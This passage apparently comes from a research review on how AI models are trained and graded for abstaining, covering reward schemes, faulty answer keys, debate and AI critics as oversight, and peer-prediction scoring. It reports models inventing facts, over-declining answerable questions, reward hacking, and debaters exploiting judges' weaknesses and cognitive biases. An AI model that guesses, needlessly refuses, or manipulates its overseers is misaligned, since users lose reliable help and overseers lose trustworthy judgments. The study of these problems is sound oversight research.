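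Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and models trained to reason at length before answering were worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics, where reasoning had made them more accurate. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, they often invented one. Some gave a definite answer even though their reasoning included doubts.

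This fits the argument about accuracy scores, because developers usually train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward only correct answers. In a family of models whose developers had published every stage of training, abstention got worse at the stage that used this method.

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from early 2025 or earlier, but later tests had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and again finds that reasoning training widens the gap between answering well and abstaining well. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models decline unsuitable instructions for robots, reports that GPT-5.4 models abstained less when they had more time to reason.

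In October 2026, Wilcox and colleagues tested eight current models on their Arctic questions with the right option replaced by a wrong one. Every model abstained more often than on the original questions, but only by 5 percentage points on average. The increase was clearly more than chance for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Abstention rates on the original questions had a 63-point spread between models, so how often a model abstained depended far more on which model it was than on whether the options included a right answer.

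Labels of this kind have the same weakness as those in *Know2Guess*. PGGB would be labelled answerable, and abstaining on it would count as a mistake, regardless of what the model knew.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can use a key for training as well as testing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention r and an error −L. Answering then earns more on average when

p > (r + L) / (1 + L).

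*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version, with r = 0 and L = 1, to train a Llama model on factual questions with retrieved documents. Mohamadi and colleagues also kept r at 0 but trained a separate model for each of several values of the penalty L, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixed L at 1 and varied r, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams (the MedMCQA dataset).

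| Study and task | Reward for correct / abstain / wrong | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, factual questions | before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| | 1 / −1 / −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| | 1 / 0 / −1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, competition mathematics | 1 / 0 / 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| | 1 / 0 / −1 | 87.6% | 6.2% | 6.25% |
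| | 1 / 0 / −10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% |
| Jha and colleagues, medical exams (Qwen model) | before training | 65.4% | 7.3% | 27.3% |
| | 1 / 0.3 / −1 | 48.0% | 41.0% | 10.3% |

The results from Wei and colleagues are the most encouraging. Compared with the model trained to treat abstentions as errors, the one with the three-way reward gave 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. Wei and colleagues also tried giving an abstention 1 point whenever the model had failed a question in all 256 earlier attempts, which amounts to adding a forced-answer test to the reward. This did slightly worse than the simple version, perhaps because what the model knew changed during training while the test results stayed fixed.

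They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, since rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 gave lower scores. But their main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it also gives an abstention 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how bad an error is.

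Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether their models declined the right problems. The model with no penalty for wrong answers was right 88.5% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time on problems that the model with a penalty of 1 usually declined. With a penalty of 10, the declined problems were much easier, and the model with no penalty got 75% of them right. Those abstentions were still justified as a group, because at that penalty a model should answer only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right. A rater with the answer key might call most of them needless.

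A single model that adjusts to the penalty given in the prompt would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model to do this, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

### Why some models stop answering

Jha and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Granite, which got about 47% of the medical questions right before training. The formula goes a long way towards explaining what happened to it:

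| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Questions Granite declined |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% |

Declining everything isn't necessarily a failure of training. It is the best response to a threshold of 0.65 for a model that is right 47% of the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Granite could distinguish them to some extent, since it was right on about 70% of the questions it still answered at a reward of 0. The Qwen model started with higher accuracy and kept answering more than half of the questions at a reward of 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

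When Jha and colleagues moved Granite to mathematics problems without answer options, it didn't learn to abstain, because it had almost never abstained before training and there were hardly any abstentions to reward. They then taught it to say "I don't know" on a random 30% of the training examples before the reward training. The resulting model declined 39% of the problems, got 26% wrong and 35% right. The version that never abstained got 34% wrong and 66% right. By these figures, the abstaining model is better only if an error does nearly four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The abstaining model was also less accurate on the problems it did answer than the version that answered everything.

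### Rewards that depend on the question's label

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used a different reward that depends on whether the question has an answer. In one example, a problem defines a number x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A good response says that y is missing. Abstaining on such a question earns 0.3 points, or 1 point if the response also identifies what is missing. Another model checks this against a reference explanation. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1.

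Training raised the share of unanswerable questions on which their small Qwen model abstained from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the trained model correctly explained the problem on 55.1%. It also answered more of the answerable questions correctly (57.2%, up from 48.8%), while unnecessary abstentions rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without the −1 for declining an answerable question, unnecessary abstentions reached 36.2%.

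That penalty teaches a model to recognise defective questions, but it also rewards guessing when the model can't answer a sound one. Suppose a model can tell that PGGB is a real abbreviation but can't expand it. A false expansion earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the model scores higher by making something up. To maximise its expected reward, a model with no chance of answering correctly should abstain only if it estimates a more than 50% chance that the question is unanswerable. The 20.4% may also include many questions that the model would have got wrong, and declining those would have been right under the rewards that Wei and colleagues used.

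### From exam questions to ordinary requests

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so training on questions that do is useful mainly if what the model learns carries over to the rest. Wei and colleagues found that it carries over to other tests with short answers. They trained a model on one set of factual questions and tested it on three others, where errors fell by 26 to 57 percentage points and correct answers increased. On school mathematics, the trained model declined only 2.7% of the problems and was slightly more accurate than before. A model trained by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge declined 91.3% of the same problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them.

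Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar result in medicine. They trained models on short exam questions, with a median of about ten words, and tested them on questions with patient descriptions of more than 100 words. The model with a penalty of 5 was right on 87.0% of the questions it answered in the familiar format and 85.7% in the new one. But it had mostly learned to decline, answering only 7% and 6% of the questions respectively.

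None of these studies tested open-ended requests, and Liang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their model's behaviour would transfer. It might if training teaches a model to act on its own confidence, since that confidence should also be available when the model writes an email or a plan. But the model may instead learn that certain prompts call for "I don't know". Moon trained OLMo 3, by imitation rather than with rewards, to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of the questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 93%. Abstention that depends this much on a prompt's wording is unlikely to carry over to the variety of real requests.

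An open-ended request also changes what abstaining means. Suppose a user asks for a guide to installing and running PGGB, and the model has learned how to install most genome software but not which settings PGGB needs. It should write the part it has learned and mark the settings as uncertain. Declining the whole task or inventing the settings would be a poor response. The three-way rewards give one score to the whole response, so they don't indicate where in the guide to stop. A developer would need to check each claim separately and decide how heavily to penalize an omission. Without an answer key for every claim, raters would again have to do that work.

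### When the key is wrong

A wrong key rejects correct answers. In the small model of the rater, this raises the false alarm rate, f, while the error detection rate stays near 100%. If abstentions earn a credit of a, the threshold becomes

a / (1 − f).

If declining earns a credit of 0.75 and 10% of the keys are wrong, the model should answer only when it is more than 83% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 91% if 18% of the keys are wrong, which is the disagreement rate that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam reported. At FutureHouse's figure of 29%, the model should never answer. Mistakes in the key therefore encourage the model to decline, which is the opposite of the effect of trusting raters who don't know the answer.

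This calculation assumes that the model doesn't make the same mistakes as the answer key. When it does, perhaps because both rely on the same outdated source, the false answer gets full marks and training reinforces it.

Wrongly matching answers to the key has the same effect as a faulty key. Mohamadi and colleagues found that between 10% and 21% of the mathematics answers they marked wrong differed from the key only in notation, such as two ways of typesetting a fraction. These made up at most 1.2% of all responses, so they changed the threshold very little. But they accounted for a larger share of the apparent errors in most of the models trained with a penalty, because those models made fewer real errors. The more careful a model becomes, the more its remaining apparent errors need checking by someone who can tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

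## Can debate or AI criticism let a judge decide without knowing the answer?

When there is no answer key, a second AI can do some of the checking, because it is usually easier to recognise a flaw that someone else has pointed out than to find it alone. If an AI says that PGGB stands for "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", a rater who has never worked with genomes has no reason to doubt it. But if a second AI objects that PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder and links to the software's own page, the rater only has to open the link.

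In a debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, trace the idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who hoped that training AI systems to win debates would teach them to tell the truth. Their hope depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

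### How a debate runs

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Their procedure had four steps:

1. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and says how likely each one seems.
2. Two debaters, each assigned one of the answers, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. Each reply has at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software marks as genuine.
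4. After each round, the judge gives new probabilities and either ends the debate or asks for another round.

If the judge gives the correct answer a final probability of p after asking for t extra rounds, the judge's score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who stops at 80% after two extra rounds scores −0.42 if the favoured answer is correct and −2.42 if it is wrong. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting the probabilities they really believe. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability the judge gives their side.

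Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser's assigned answer is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater hears only from an AI and can't tell when it is wrong.

### From no benefit to some benefit

The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Quotations chosen by someone who had read the story made them more accurate, but adding an argument for each answer did not improve accuracy further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same researchers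 added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment, and again found no benefit.

Michael and colleagues let debates run longer and recruited better debaters, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right more often after debates than after consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and it was bad at defending wrong answers.

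Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got stronger arguments from AI debaters by generating 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. More recent experiments have moved away from fiction. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

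| Experiment | Accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% (consultancy), 63.2% (debate) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
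| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 51.3% (consultancy), 41.3% (debate) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

In the last experiment, the judges in the debate condition happened to start well below chance accuracy, so much of their gain only brought them back to chance. Their final accuracy was about nine points higher than that of judges in the consultancy condition, a difference that could be random with roughly 100 people per condition. Khan and colleagues found much stronger results, but their debaters could show the judge verified quotations from a text the judge had never seen. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story.

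Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much the benefit of debate depends on hiding a text from the judge, using nine tasks and AI models as judges. Debate was better than consultancy across the tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, most judges did better with a debate than without any help, but they did best when they could read the article themselves. On questions without a hidden article, such as mathematics and science problems, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did better without it.

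Rebuttals may also help judges less than hearing both sides does. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were right on 65.7% of the hard questions after a debate and on 56.7% after hearing one consultant. They were right on 62.0% after hearing a separate consultant for each answer, with no rebuttals.

A short debate did not help the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues, described earlier. On sentences where the AI tool was unsure, some raters saw two write-ups by the tool, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. They did no better than raters without help, and worse than raters who saw only the search results and quotations. Unlike single write-ups with a verdict, though, the debate didn't mislead raters.

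### One adviser makes judges too trusting

Consultancy comes closest to ordinary rating, and the experiments show which mistakes it causes. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges rejected the AI's position in about 37% of the consultancies where it was wrong and in 16% of those where it was right. In the small model of the rater, these are the error detection rate and the false alarm rate. The table applies that model, with half credit for an abstention, to this and two other groups. The 12% is an estimate from the overall accuracy.

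| Adviser | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Answer threshold at half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 16% | none (always answer) |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 60% | 12% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 87% | 26% | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's judges would therefore have taught an AI to answer every question. The original GPT-4's judges could tell when it had to defend a wrong answer, so they would have taught an AI to be slightly too cautious. Judges may not be able to tell when an AI believes its own wrong answer.

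A debate can correct the bias even if the judge still makes many mistakes. Suppose the judge picks the correct side with probability q, whichever side that is. The judge then rejects wrong answers at a rate of q and correct ones at a rate of 1 − q, and the threshold at half credit is

(0.5 − (1 − q)) / (q − (1 − q)) = 0.5

for any q above 0.5. A judge who is right 70% of the time adds a lot of noise but doesn't favour guessing. To get a threshold of 0.75, the developer would raise the credit for an abstention to 0.6. This does assume that whenever the AI's answer is wrong, its opponent has the right one to defend.

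Kenton and colleagues found the same kind of shift when the AI could choose which answer to argue for, as a chatbot does. When the AI argued alone, judges were about equally convinced whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would not teach it to decline the questions it would get wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

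### When neither answer deserves to win

All these experiments gave the judge two answers, one of which was correct. That excludes the cases where abstaining matters most, such as a question that nobody can answer or one that both debaters get wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which compares debate with a more cooperative procedure, comes closer to real disputes because its experiments kept only questions on which two AI experts had disagreed without being told to. But if two chatbots give the same false expansion of PGGB, there is no disagreement to resolve.

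In their second experiment, Parrish and colleagues did let judges abstain. Under one scoring rule, abstaining was the better choice for judges who were less than 60% sure, and under the other for those less than 75% sure. These are the results after counter-arguments:

| What judges saw | Abstain below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
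| Story, quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Among judges who read arguments, the stricter rule raised the abstention rate by 14.9 percentage points and reduced correct and wrong answers by about the same amount. If the two rounds are comparable, judges would have been right on only about half of the extra questions they declined, so declining them made sense at a 75% threshold. The arguments made no reliable difference under either rule.

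Developers can get a similar effect by discarding the judge's low-confidence verdicts. When Khan and colleagues dropped verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and judges were right on 94% of them. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, an 85% cut-off raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

A judge who abstains in this way can't tell who is right. Ruling that the evidence doesn't settle the question is different, and would support an AI that declined to answer. Fact-checking comes closer to this second kind of verdict. According to *MiniVer-V* (2026), two standard collections of claims, FEVER and AVeriTeC, both have a category for "not enough evidence". *Debating Truth* (2025) describes a system in which AI debaters argue over AVeriTeC claims and an AI moderator decides. The system's accuracy was about 72% to 73% with three different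 models as debaters, but this overall figure doesn't show how well the moderator recognised missing evidence.

AI judges may also handle such a category badly. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that they underuse verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow them. It also separates insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence, where good sources support both sides. A judge can be confident in one answer and still overlook such a conflict. A verdict of "not enough information" may also not come from the judge. In one fact-checking system, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced 18 of 33 such verdicts to an automatic rule that had overridden the judge's decision.

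### A debate about an abstention

No published experiment seems to have had debaters argue over whether an AI was right to abstain. Suppose an AI without a search tool has replied "I don't know what PGGB stands for." Debater A must argue that the AI could have answered, and debater B that it did not have enough evidence. A links to the paper that introduced the PanGenome Graph Builder. B replies that the user gave no context and that three leading chatbots got the name wrong.

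A judge who knows no genetics can open the link and see that the name fits the letters and refers to real software. A should therefore win, but the verdict shows only that the question had a findable answer, not how likely this AI was to give it. B's point about the other chatbots is relevant to that likelihood, but they are different models. If the developer treats A's win as proof that the AI was wrong to decline, the AI will learn to guess at any question that somebody else can answer.

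The debate still gives the developer a reference answer for grading a forced-answer test. If the model rarely gives the right name when forced to answer, it was right to decline, even though A won the debate.

B has a better case with the dog owner who asked for a dose of prednisone. A could offer the dose for an average dog, but B can point out that the dose depends on weight, which the question doesn't mention. The judge can check both points without veterinary training. This verdict is more informative about the model, because it couldn't have calculated the dose however much it knew. The judge would still have to decide whether the model should have asked for the weight instead of just declining.

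Most questions are harder for B than this one. One good source proves an answer exists, but a failed search by A doesn't prove there is none.

The rules can also give B a reason to hide the truth. Suppose A claims that the AI should have answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". B could refute this by giving the real name with a link, but that would concede that the question could have been answered. B therefore does better to cast doubt on A's source and leave the judge with no answer. To avoid this, the developer could limit the debate to whether a proposed answer is true, and use the forced-answer test to estimate the model's own chance of success.

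Some debates will end with the judge undecided. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that arguments may become too complex for the judge to follow. If the developer rules against the abstention whenever the judge is undecided, A can win by confusing the judge. If the developer rules in favor of the abstention, B can win the same way.

### AI critics

A critic can challenge an AI's answer for the rater without a full debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in programs written by ChatGPT. They first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe each one. Contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a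 critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into programs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per program. On programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The AI critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, and most of those tasks didn't involve programming.

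The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques included more real problems, but also more invented ones and trivial complaints, so the researchers added a setting to control the trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while reporting fewer false ones. These contractors could read the code, though. A rater who knows nothing about genomes may not recognise an invented objection to a correct answer.

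False objections change what an AI learns. Take a rater who catches 40% of errors and rejects 10% of correct answers, and suppose that a critic raises the share of errors caught to 70%. The answer threshold at half credit then depends on how many correct answers the critic talks the rater out of:

| Correct answers rejected with the critic's help | Answer threshold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 28% | 0.48 |
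| 46% | 0.83 |

This rater would teach the AI to answer every question if there were no critic, and to decline questions it would usually get right if the critic invented too many convincing flaws.

One safeguard is to let the first AI reply to criticism. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first responds, and an AI judge decides. According to the title, training this way reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. When a model answers "I don't know", the critic has no false claim to find and can only argue that an answer was available, as debater A did.

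### Winning by persuasion

In debates that Khan and colleagues ran with AI judges, more persuasive models made the judges more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the correct answer more. This is evidence against the main objection to debate, that a judge who doesn't know the answer may reward the better speaker. In consultancies, though, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate. The judges also saw verified quotations, and the models had already received training that encouraged honesty, so the debate result may not hold without these conditions.

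*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway human judges. AI debaters argued over who was guilty in four detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side repeated early information, hid a logical fallacy, added jargon or made longer arguments. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge and never backfired with the others, so a typical attempt might have less effect, though a model trained to win could find better tricks.

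Noticing a trick seemed to help participants resist it. The 30% who correctly identified which side had used one voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order appeared to have a far larger effect than any of the tricks, but it was fixed within each story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may have arisen because the first two stories were easier to judge.

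Participants who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been better judges to begin with, but a developer could test whether the others become more accurate when asked to check the evidence before they vote. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before the other debater could respond. This mistake is simpler to fix, because requiring one more round would prevent it.

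Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI isn't a reliable solution. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same kind of debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. They also cite a training experiment with a weaker AI judge in which accuracy on mathematics problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

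## Can declining be judged when nobody yet knows the answer?

A debate can reveal the right answer only if one of the debaters knows it. For some questions nobody does, because the event hasn't happened yet or the research isn't finished. Raters can grade a response to such a question once the answer is known. Until then, they can only compare the response with other AIs' responses, or look for flaws in the answers an AI gives when it tries to answer.

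### Waiting for the outcome

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts of world events, asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack attributed to a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The question closed that day with the answer "No". If an AI had answered "I don't know" in the spring, its answer would be no easier to grade in July, because it gave no forecast to compare with the outcome. The developer therefore has to ask for a probability at the time, even if the AI declines to answer yes or no.

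The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An AI that gave the cyberattack a 10% chance scores 0.01, one that said 50% scores 0.25, and one that said 90% scores 0.81. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p scores on average

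q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same for every forecast, so the AI does best by giving its real estimate.

Counting "I don't know" as a 50% forecast would avoid the extra question, but it penalizes abstaining on rare events. If attacks like this happen in 5% of comparable periods, an AI that knows only that rate and forecasts 5% gets an average Brier score of about 0.05 (lower is better). An AI that abstains always gets 0.25, even though it may know just as much.

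The recorded probabilities also make it possible to run the forced-answer test later, once the outcomes are known. Suppose an AI should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, and it declined 100 forecasting questions, giving its most likely answer a 60% chance on each. If about 60 of those answers turn out right, the AI was justified in declining the questions as a group. If 85 turn out right, it declined too often. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, but only if the outcomes are independent, and they may not be, since a single war could decide a dozen of them.

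The answer to a single question, once known, doesn't show that the AI was wrong to decline, just as a lucky guess doesn't show that it was right to guess. A rater who knows the answer may think it was obvious at the time, so the developer should keep a record of what the AI could have looked up then.

Open research questions have no set date for an answer, and those answered within a year were probably the closest to a solution. A developer who grades only these will be biased toward thinking the AI declined too often.

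### When "unknown" goes out of date

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues count a question's answer as unknown if none is documented and commonly agreed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026) tests models on 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, including questions whose answer is "not known to anyone at present". Soon afterwards, two of the best-known open questions in mathematics were settled within two weeks of each other.

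On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal Claude model. An operator is a rule for moving the points of a space, and the problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the subspace containing only zero. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

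An AI asked in October whether the Riemann hypothesis was true should have said that nobody had proved it. It could usefully have added that most mathematicians expected it to be true. By December, "nobody knows" was false, and an AI with an up-to-date answer would lose marks on a test that still used the old label. An AI that can't search the web and finished training in the summer should say that the problem was open as of its training data. The label therefore needs a date, and the grader needs to know which tools the AI had.

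The two results also make an unknown answer a weaker reason to abstain. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that categories of unanswerable questions are the same for every model. Treating unsolved problems this way did little harm while AIs could only repeat what people had already found out. But Claude found a counterexample that no mathematician had, so "nobody knows" no longer implies that a given AI can't find out. A chatbot with a minute to reply was still right to decline the invariant subspace problem in November. To judge whether a research model with a large budget was right to decline, the developer would have to ask how likely it was to succeed within that budget.

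Some "unknown" labels are wrong from the start. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). An AI that had called those 14 problems unsolved would have been wrong, even if a list of open problems included them. The share of already solved problems is probably lower among all problems listed as open, because a problem with a published solution is easier for an AI to solve.

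Everyday questions can also be wrongly labeled unanswerable. One public collection of supposedly unanswerable questions includes "Why do black lights look purple?" They do because the lamps give off some visible violet light along with the ultraviolet. Another question in the collection is whether humans evolved from ape-like creatures. Under these labels, an AI that correctly answered either question would be counted as failing to abstain.

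### Scoring AIs against each other

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest reports that nobody can check. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores each person's report by how well it predicts someone else's.

Suppose two AIs each judge whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a question. It is sufficient for half of the questions, and each AI gets the right impression 80% of the time, independently of the other. If the first AI has the impression that the evidence is sufficient, the second will share it with probability

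0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the first AI's impression is "insufficient", the chance that the second thinks "sufficient" is 0.32. The organiser turns the first AI's report into one of these two forecasts and uses the Brier score to grade it against the second AI's report. If the second AI is honest, the first averages 0.22 when it reports its real impression and 0.35 when it reports the opposite. Lower Brier scores are better, so the first AI does better by being honest, even though nobody knows whether the evidence was sufficient.

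This assumes that the organiser knows how often evidence is sufficient and how accurate the AIs are, that the AIs' mistakes are independent, and that each AI expects the other to be honest. The last assumption matters a great deal. If both AIs say "insufficient" every time, the forecast is 0.32, the second AI never says "sufficient", and the score is 0.32², or about 0.10. Both therefore do better by declining everything than by being honest.

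Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) found a way to remove this advantage when the AIs judge many questions. They reward agreement on the same question and subtract the rate of agreement between reports on different questions. Two AIs that always decline agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest AIs agree 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so they earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18.

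This version still fails when the AIs share errors. Suppose half of the questions contain an unfamiliar abbreviation, and both AIs decline those and answer the rest. They always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5, far more than the honest pair.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), needs less knowledge on the organiser's part. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. An answer then earns

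ln(actual share / average predicted share),

with a particular kind of average, the geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of a large group of AIs say that a question can't be answered yet, but the AIs had predicted, on average, that only 20% would say so. Those 40% each score ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. The other 60% said that it can be answered, against a prediction of 80%, so they each score ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than expected. This could happen if some AIs noticed a gap in the evidence and knew that others would miss it, while the rest didn't expect anyone to object.

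Prelec's proof that the scoring rewards honesty assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, form their opinions independently and update them rationally. The scoring also doesn't test whether an honest answer is true. If 60% of the AIs share a false belief and the average prediction was that 40% would, the false belief scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If all of them decline out of habit and everyone predicts it, each scores ln(1/1) = 0, whether or not declining was right.

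In practice, comparing models this way can tell us something about their quality. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to three Llama models of different sizes, with a smaller Mistral model as the only expert. Across 85 subject areas, the larger models scored higher, and scores rose with accuracy. The theory alone predicts this only for models trained on the peer prediction reward, which these were not. But averages over subjects can look sensible even if the models share many individual mistakes, and a judgment about a single abstention would be much less reliable.

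### Looking for flaws in an answer

A checker can also examine a proposed answer without knowing the right one. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had attracted enough views and votes, and seemed clear and difficult to AI and human reviewers. They acknowledge that some of the questions may be unsolved only because few people tried to answer them.

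Their validators are language models that look for reasons to reject an answer. The main version first infers what question the answer would fit and compares that with the actual question, then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any run fails.

To measure how well this works, Nie and colleagues had the validators judge AI answers to 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam without seeing the answer key. Only 13% of the answers were correct. The first three columns of figures follow from their results, and the last applies the small model of the rater with half credit for abstentions.

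| Validator | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were correct | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 11% | 9% | 13% | none (always answer) |
| o3, simple prompt | 55% | 22% | 21% | 0.15 |
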